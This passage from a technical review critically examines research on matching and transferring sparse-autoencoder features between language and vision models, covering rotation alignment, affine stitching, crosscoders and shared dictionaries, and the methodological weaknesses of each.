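Suppose the inputs are nine colours whose hues are evenly spaced around a circle. Moving every colour one place round leaves all the distances in $D$ unchanged. If we apply this shift before any relabelling, the sum stays the same, so the correct relabelling ties with eight rotated versions and with reflected ones. Adding more evenly spaced hues doesn't break these ties, because the larger set has the same kind of symmetry.

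Choosing colours that also vary in brightness and saturation helps. Xu and Kanan tried to match two halves of the units in each of 93 representations from image models. Replacing the evenly spaced hues with nine such colours reduced the share of badly wrong answers from 75% to 2%.

Researchers comparing networks normally know which inputs correspond, so the theorem doesn't directly apply. Xu and Kanan suggest that a similar problem could affect feature matching. In the earlier stitching example, where every question is polite and every statement impolite, a "question" latent and a "polite" latent could have identical activations. Pairing "question" with "question" would then score no better than pairing it with "polite", however many such inputs we added. Xu and Kanan have not tested this extension, and nobody knows how often real features are this hard to distinguish in ordinary text or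 images.

Symmetric inputs can also make equivalent networks look different. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that such inputs allow many equally good representations, from ones that keep features separate to ones that mix them all. These representations can have different similarity matrices, so a low similarity score between two networks does not necessarily mean that they differ in function.

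### Split and merged features

One-to-one matching assumes that each feature has a single counterpart. Suppose a small SAE has a "question" latent that fires on half of the inputs, while a larger one has "polite question" and "impolite question" latents that each fire on a quarter. If every latent equals 1 when it fires, the correlation between "question" and either narrower latent is 0.58. Both pairs fail a threshold of 0.7, even though the sum of the two narrower latents matches "question" perfectly.

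A fair test must therefore allow several latents together to replace one. Li tried one method that added up to eight latents from the second SAE, one at a time, to reproduce the original latent's contribution, and another that fitted a weighted sum of all the latents in the second SAE. For DINOv2 layer 11, the first method passed the output test for 1,795 of the 2,560 pairs and the second for 1,852, compared with 1,790 for single matches. Among pairs with at least one cosine at or below 0.7, the weighted sums passed in at most 11 cases in any setting. Splitting therefore explains few of the failures in this experiment. However, the SAEs in each setting were all the same size, and splits are more likely between dictionaries of different sizes.

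Peng and colleagues tracked how a latent split across SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. In the smallest SAE, one latent fired on nearly all words that begin with "a". In the SAE with 2,048 latents, separate latents had appeared for words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as", and the general latent fired on only 24% to 39% of those words. In much larger SAEs, a general "a" latent reappeared alongside the narrower ones.

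Their theory predicts this pattern. A small dictionary saves space by merging features that often occur together, and a large enough one has room to represent both the general feature and its special cases. But when they let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest ones, the "a" latent no longer disappeared temporarily. The split therefore seems to come mainly from the limit on active latents, not from dictionary size alone. Someone who matched the latents of two of these SAEs one to one might conclude that one SAE lacked the "a" feature, when it had only divided the feature among several latents.

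## Can a feature dictionary be carried from one network to another?

Researchers often want to go beyond pairing similar latents and reuse a whole dictionary, with its labels, on a different network. If the second network's activations are $Ah$ wherever the first network's are $h$, for some invertible matrix $A$, we can multiply the decoder directions by $A$ and the encoder rows by its inverse transpose, as for any change of coordinates. But such an $A$ may not exist, and a matrix that fits the activations well may still fail to carry the features over.

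The usual measure of success is explained variance (EV), which is 1 for perfect reconstruction, 0 for always predicting the mean activation, and negative for anything worse.

### One rotation between two seeds

Jordan McCann's *Polymorphism Is Rotation* tested the simplest case, in which $A$ is a rotation, on two kinds of network. The first is a transformer with 104,448 parameters and 64 coordinates in its residual stream. It takes sequences of three types of bracket and outputs the type, the nesting depth and whether the sequence is valid so far. The second is Pythia-70m, a small language model with 512 coordinates and with nine independently trained seeds publicly available.

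McCann trained an SAE on one seed, with an L1 penalty and eight latents per coordinate, and applied it unchanged to the other seeds. McCann then ran the same inputs through both networks, used Procrustes alignment to find the best rotation between their activations, and tried again:

| Networks | EV without rotation | EV after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket transformers with the same input and output weights | negative at all internal sites | 0.976 to 0.990 |
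| Bracket transformers with nothing in common | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 |
| Pythia-70m | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |

On Pythia, explained variance without rotation was negative from the output of the third block onwards. For the bracket transformers with common input and output weights, explained variance with rotation was within 0.025 of the SAE's score on the seed it was trained on.

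These results leave little doubt that an SAE from one seed is useless on another seed's raw activations. McCann draws the stronger conclusion that dictionaries are universal up to a rotation.

### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

A control in the same study casts doubt on that conclusion. McCann applied the bracket SAEs to Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations and got an EV between 0.94 and 0.98. McCann uses this to show how badly the unrotated transfer fails, since even noise does better. But it also shows that an SAE can reach nearly the same EV on data that match the network's activations only in mean and covariance. A rotation that only aligned the covariance matrices of two seeds might therefore produce most of the recovery.

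The running example shows how this can happen. Suppose an SAE for Network A has four latents, "question", "statement", "polite" and "impolite", which point in the four directions along A's axes. Any number of them can fire at once. These latents can reconstruct any point in the plane, so the SAE also has an EV of 1 on Network B, whose activations are rotated 45 degrees from A's. But in B the "question" latent fires only for polite questions, and its correlation with the same latent in A is 0.58.

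An unknown rotation harms reconstruction more with real activations, because they vary mainly in certain directions and often lie to one side of the origin. The SAE learns to reconstruct activations in that region, and the rotation moves them out of it. A useful control would be to rotate one seed's principal components onto the other's with randomly chosen signs. This would align the covariance matrices about as well as any rotation can, but scramble the features. If the explained variance still recovered, we could not infer anything about the features from that recovery.

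Firing patterns are better evidence because they depend on which latent responds to which token. McCann applied one SAE to two Pythia seeds and correlated each latent's activations on one seed with its activations on the other, across tokens. Depending on the site, the average correlation was 0.01 to 0.08 before the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it. Between 15% and 51% of latents had correlations above 0.5. On the bracket transformers, the averages after rotation were 0.27 to 0.74.

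McCann concludes that rotation explains most of the difference between seeds and leaves a small residual. But the residual is large for individual latents, since a correlation of 0.44 means that a latent's activations in one seed predict only 19% of their variance in the other. The improvement from rotation also needs to be compared with a baseline of random directions, because rotation brings the two seeds' activations for each token closer together, so readings along random directions will correlate too.

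McCann searched for rotations, reorderings and rescalings that would turn one bracket transformer's weights into those of another trained from a different seed, and none came close. After the best alignment, the outputs of three of the four pairs agreed almost perfectly, but the causal effects of removing each of the ten attention heads and MLPs correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 between seeds. The networks therefore don't seem to be rotated copies of each other, even though a rotation matches their activations well.

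### Decoder cosines that are too high

McCann also trained a separate SAE on each Pythia seed and matched their decoder directions without rotating them. At intermediate layers, at least 99% of latents had a match with cosine similarity above 0.5, and the best matches averaged 0.91 to 0.93. McCann interprets this to mean that the decoders agree but the encoders do not, a difference that comparing decoders alone does not reveal.

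That explanation doesn't fit the random rotation between the seeds. Decoder directions are in the same coordinates as the activations they reconstruct, so if the activations rotate, the decoder directions should rotate with them. With 4,096 latents in 512 dimensions, the best match between randomly rotated dictionaries should have a cosine below 0.2.

The figure is also high compared with those for SAEs trained on a single network, where no rotation is involved. Song and colleagues report an average match of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on a language model, and Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of latents recurred in their largest comparison. EleutherAI found that 53% recurred between two SAEs on Pythia-160m. It also cites earlier work in which SAEs with an L1 penalty, the type McCann used, were more stable, but even a perfectly stable SAE's features should rotate with its network's coordinates.

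One possible cause is that all the SAEs started from the same random weights. Suppose a decoder direction starts out the same in two SAEs, and training turns each copy by an angle $\varphi$ in unrelated directions. The cosine between them is then $\cos^2\varphi$, so a value of 0.92 means each turned by only about 16 degrees. The decoder directions of latents that never fire would hardly move.

It is plausible that the Pythia SAEs' directions moved little during training. McCann lists 256 sequences of 256 tokens for training and evaluating them, or about 65,500 tokens, while Gerasimov and colleagues used at least 10 million for GPT-2. Identical starting directions also explained much of the apparent stability of archetypal SAEs. For the Pythia SAEs, this explanation is still only a hypothesis, because neither the paper nor McCann's summary, *Features of SAEs are universal*, says how they were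 initialised. The code is public, so others can check.

We can also test this without the training code by rotating one dictionary into the other network's coordinates and matching again. The cosines should rise if the decoders follow the networks' features, and fall to the chance level if the decoders have kept their common starting directions.

### Would any two networks differ by a random rotation?

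McCann claims that the rotation $R$ between two seeds is uniformly random, so that no rotation is more likely than any other. (Mathematicians call this the Haar distribution.) One piece of evidence is the distance between $R$ and the identity matrix $I$,

$$\lVert R-I\rVert_F^2=2d-2\,\mathrm{tr}(R).$$

The trace of a random rotation is typically between −2 and 2, so for $d=512$ its Frobenius distance from the identity should be close to $\sqrt{1024}=32$. The average distance across 56 comparisons was 31.99. If 20 axes had stayed fixed and the rest had rotated at random, the distance would have been about 31.4, so networks trained from different seeds can't have many axes in common.

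McCann's other main test compares the eigenvalues of $R$ with those of random rotations. This can't rule out structure in general, because eigenvalues don't show which directions $R$ maps to which. For example, shifting every coordinate into the next position is a highly structured rotation or reflection, but its eigenvalues are evenly spaced around the unit circle, and it is also at a distance of 32 from the identity. McCann did rule out this particular case by checking that $R$ is not close to a permutation.

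The reported p-values are also unreliable. They were about 1.000 in all 56 comparisons, whereas valid p-values would be spread between 0 and 1 if the rotations were random. The test assumes independent values, but the eigenvalues of a random rotation are spaced more evenly than independent values would be.

The claim may still be close to the truth, because it almost follows from random initialisation. Suppose the starting weights are Gaussian, so any rotation of them is equally likely, and training works the same way in any rotated coordinates. Rotating the second network's starting weights by an orthogonal matrix $Q$ then rotates the trained network by $Q$, which changes the fitted rotation from $R$ to $Q^\top R$. Since both starting points were equally likely, $R$ and $Q^\top R$ must have the same distribution for every $Q$, and only the uniform distribution has this property.

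This argument doesn't require the networks to learn the same features, or even the same task. Real training violates its assumptions, since Adam makes the coordinate basis privileged and LayerNorm treats one direction differently from the rest. The results suggest that neither has much effect on the overall rotation between seeds, but they don't suggest that random rotations are a sign of shared features.

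McCann also compared two stages of the same training run, steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia seed, and found a distance of 16.81, about half the value for separate seeds. Almost all random rotations lie very close to a distance of 32, so one at 16.81 would practically never occur by chance, and McCann's description of it as covering half of the space of rotations is misleading. A distance of 16.81 means that $R$ has an average diagonal entry of 0.72, so much of the coordinate system persists during training. The rotation raised the EV from −0.86 to 0.73, compared with 0.91 for the SAE on its own data. McCann stresses that this is a single pair at a single layer.

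### Steering vectors in the wrong coordinates

McCann made steering vectors from differences in average activations in bracket transformers and applied them, without rotation, to transformers trained from other seeds. All the transformers shared the same input and output weights. A vector for nesting depth had 1.02 times its original effect in other seeds, probably because the shared output weights fix that direction. A vector that suppresses the "invalid" signal needed about four times the steering strength. A third, for closing brackets, had no effect on its own seed at low strength but reduced accuracy by 0.183 in others.

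McCann tested vectors for sentiment, the choice between two names and the size of numbers on Pythia models trained from different seeds, which have no weights in common. The vectors changed the output 1.8 to 10 times as much in other models as in the one they came from. McCann calls this inverted transfer and says that the vectors steer the other models in the opposite direction.

The Pythia experiment measured the change with the KL divergence, which is never negative and so can't show the direction of an effect. A random rotation also wouldn't be expected to reverse the effect. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between a vector and its randomly rotated version is usually within 0.09 of zero, so the unrotated vector should push in an unrelated direction. It is unclear why it disturbs the output more than the original does.

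The obvious next step is to rotate steering vectors before applying them to another network. The abstract of *Polymorphism Is Rotation* says that the rotation transfers steering vectors, but the experiments applied only unrotated vectors. *Features of SAEs are universal* more accurately lists the benefit of rotation as a prediction.

### Affine maps between model sizes

A rotation can't connect layers of different widths. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) instead trained affine maps between a small and a large model of the same family. For each pair, $P_\uparrow$ maps the smaller model's activations to the larger model, and $P_\downarrow$ maps in the other direction. They trained both maps to reproduce the target model's activations, with a penalty that encouraged each to undo the other.

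An SAE from the small model can then run on the large one. Its decoder directions $d$ and encoder rows $w$ become

$$d'=P_\uparrow d,\qquad w'=P_\downarrow^\top w,$$

with matching changes to the biases. This is the usual transformation law, except that the downward map takes the place of an inverse, which a non-square matrix doesn't have.

The table shows how well each pair predicts the next token when the computation starts in one model and finishes in the other. The numbers are losses, so lower is better:

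| Pair | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m and 160m | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe these results as close to the original models' performance, which is fair for GPT-2. But feeding Gemma 2B's activations into Gemma 9B raises the loss by 0.92, which means the typical probability of the correct token falls by a factor of 2.5. Mapping the small model's activations into the larger model's space and back raised the loss by less than 1% in all three pairs. This is weak evidence of shared features, because training directly optimized this round trip and a larger space can always hold a copy of a smaller one.

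SAEs moved from Gemma 2B to 9B left 21% to 42% of the variance unexplained, partly because a moved SAE's output can span at most 2,304 of the larger model's 3,584 dimensions. Moved SAEs were more useful as a starting point for further training. On the Pythia pair, training from a moved SAE reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch. This comparison includes the computation needed for the maps but assumes that the small model's SAE already exists.

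Probes transferred better than whole dictionaries. A probe trained on Pythia-70m was about as accurate on activations mapped down from Pythia-160m as a probe trained on the larger model itself. Steering vectors that change the language of Gemma's answers also worked on average after being transferred, but the results varied by language. For some languages the transferred vector was as good as the target model's own, while for others it had almost no effect. It tended to work better for more common languages.

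Chen and colleagues looked for a similar split among SAE latents in GPT-2. They had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping their structure but changing their content, and called a latent structural if it fired on every version and semantic otherwise. To measure transfer, they multiplied each latent's activation by its direct effect on the next token's score and correlated the results between the two models. Structural latents transferred fairly consistently. Semantic latents tended to transfer either very well or badly, so a map's average quality is a poor guide to whether it preserves a particular concept.

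Even a successful transfer can change what a latent does. In GPT-2 small, one latent increased an attention head's focus on the first token, which in effect switches the head off. After the transfer to GPT-2 medium, it did the same to a head there, but it also drew attention away from the first token, which the researchers found somewhat mysterious.

### Comparing dictionaries without moving them

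Another approach is to train an SAE on each model, pair the latents by their activations, and test whether the paired latents are arranged in the same way. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) does this for eight pairs of models, including Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 9B and two versions of Llama with 8 billion parameters. The models in each pair had to split text into the same tokens.

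One study matched each latent in one SAE with the latent in the other whose activations correlated with it most. It then put each SAE's decoder directions in a matrix, with matched latents in the same row, and compared the two matrices using SVCCA and RSA. These scores usually compare how two networks arrange inputs, but here they compare how two dictionaries arrange features. For example, they can show whether "king" is as far from "queen" in one dictionary as in the other. Because rotations don't affect these scores, the method needs no map between the networks.

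Lan and colleagues report high similarity between middle layers, and test whether each score could be due to chance by comparing it with the scores of randomly re-paired latents. But they first removed pairs that fired mainly on punctuation, spaces or padding, which they say raised the scores significantly. They also kept only pairs whose two latents shared a word among their five strongest activations. The results therefore apply to latents that already looked alike, not to whole dictionaries.

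McCann's summary, *Features of SAEs are universal*, mistakenly lists this study among those that infer universality from high decoder cosines. Lan and colleagues chose their method because different models have different coordinates, and several of their pairs consist of models with different widths, for which a decoder cosine is undefined.

### One dictionary for two models

We can avoid matching altogether by training one dictionary on both models. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, computes one list of coefficients $f_j$ from both models' activations and gives each latent a decoder direction in each model:

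$$h^{\text{base}}\approx b^{\text{base}}+\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}},\qquad h^{\text{chat}}\approx b^{\text{chat}}+\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

Researchers mostly use crosscoders to find out what changes when a developer fine-tunes a base model into a chat model. If $d_j^{\text{base}}$ has a length of almost zero and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$ doesn't, latent $j$ appears to exist only in the chat model.

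The shared coefficients remove the matching problem by assumption. Latent 7 is the same latent in both models because both use the same $f_7$, so the crosscoder can't show that a feature fires on different inputs in the two models. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) acknowledge a related limit: a latent that appears only in the chat model could be new, or it could be an old one that now fires on different inputs.

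They also found that crosscoders can hide features the models share. The original version penalises each coefficient multiplied by the sum of the lengths of its two decoder directions. This penalty can produce false chat-only latents in two ways.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces the crosscoder's vector for a feature to zero in the model where the feature is weak. Suppose a latent with a coefficient of 1 should contribute a vector of length 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. If the crosscoder uses length $n$ where the true length is $s$, the loss is $(s-n)^2+\lambda n$, which is lowest at $n=s-\lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative. With $\lambda=0.2$, the lengths become 0.9 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. The feature looks exclusive to the chat model even though the base model has it.

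In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared feature with two latents, one chat-only and one base-only. If the two always fire together, the penalty is the same as for one shared latent with a direction of length 1 in each model, because the lengths add up to 2 in both cases. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared latent.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues measured how much of a supposedly chat-only latent is present in the base model's activations. They found the multiple of the latent's chat contribution that best fits the base activations,

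$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_x\bigl\lVert\beta f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x)\bigr\rVert^2,$$

and divided it by the same quantity for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it. Applying the test separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its error distinguishes the two causes. Complete shrinkage leaves the feature in the error, while decoupling leaves it in the reconstruction.

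On the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the original crosscoder labelled 3,176 latents chat-only, and most failed the test. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents across a batch and doesn't penalise the lengths of their directions. Without that penalty, training doesn't push weak directions to zero, and the limit discourages duplicate latents because each active one counts towards it. This version labelled fewer latents chat-only, but most were genuine. They included latents for false statements by the user and for several kinds of refusal.

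A causal experiment supports the correction. Minder and colleagues added selected latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations, ran the chat model's later layers on the result, and measured the remaining gap between the output and the chat model's own. Of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that looked most specific to the chat model by decoder length, the more specific half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens tested, while the less specific half closed 6%. Decoder length did not identify the important latents in the original crosscoder.

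All the BatchTopK latents together closed only 59% of the gap, measured over full responses. The crosscoder's error for the chat model closed slightly more of it, so a list of chat-only latents leaves out much of what fine-tuning changed.

### Sharing that the training forces

Universal SAEs extend the idea to several models with different architectures. In the version called USAE, one randomly chosen model encodes each batch of data, and the resulting coefficients are trained to reconstruct every model's activations. This pushes latents to capture something all the models represent, but it can also force agreement among them.

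*SharedSAE* shows how strongly training can affect apparent agreement between models. It gives each of four language models with about a billion parameters its own encoder and decoder. During half of the training, all four models jointly determine which latents may fire for a piece of text. During the other half, one randomly selected model determines this for all four. The training also rewards coefficients from one model that can reconstruct another's activations.

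When the models vote together, they use the same latents by construction, which inflates the correlations between them. An earlier method called SPARC, which always selects latents jointly, had higher correlations than SharedSAE under joint voting. When each model chose its own latents, the order reversed. The table shows average explained variance across the four models. For SharedSAE and SPARC, the first column is for a model choosing alone:

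| Method | Reconstructing the same model | Reconstructing another model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAE for each model | 0.831 | – |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.749 |
| USAE | 0.760 | 0.640 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.663 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | – |

Like SPARC's, SharedSAE's numbers in the last column come from joint voting and use the size of the target model's activations to set the scale. When latents were selected for each model separately, the median correlation between a latent's activations in two models was 0.785, about 1.8 times the median for separately trained SAEs with matched latents. But training encouraged this agreement, so it doesn't show that the models would have arrived at the same latents independently.

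Training did not optimize the latents' effects on the output, so these effects provide a more independent test. Scores for how well a latent's effect on the output fits its label had an average correlation of 0.48 between models. *SharedSAE* describes this as partial functional alignment, and also reports that steering with the same latent pushed all the models towards the same concept. Labels carry over better than effects do, but only 17% of latents had a shared label that was clear in at least one model. Those labels had an average clarity of 0.85 across all four models, on a scale where 1 is best.

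A shared dictionary can also be extended to models it was not trained on. SharedSAE freezes the dictionary and trains only a new encoder and decoder for the added model. In one test on Gemma 3, this reached 98% of the explained variance of an SAE trained on that model alone, while a linear map into one of the original models reached 69%. Some of the gain may come from the flexibility of the new encoder and decoder. Repeating the procedure on a network with random weights would show how much agreement the procedure can create by itself.

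### Tests on larger models

Evidence from larger models is mostly about probes and steering vectors. Sadeghi and Becker's linear maps between models with 8 to 12 billion parameters preserved most of the probes' performance but less of the steering vectors' effect. The largest direct transfer of a whole dictionary covered here is from Gemma 2B to 9B. *SharedSAE* does not test models much larger than a billion parameters, and it cites 2026 work by Jiralerspong and Bricken that uses crosscoders to look for differences between model families.

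McCann's rotation test has not yet been run on models with more than 10 billion parameters. *Features of SAEs are universal* predicts that it would succeed on them, and says that a pair of models for which rotation didn't improve the explained variance would refute the account. That standard is too easy to meet, because aligning the covariance matrices could improve the explained variance even if no features matched. A stricter test would compare the fitted rotation with one that aligns only the covariance, and then check whether individual latents fire on the same tokens and have the same effects when removed.
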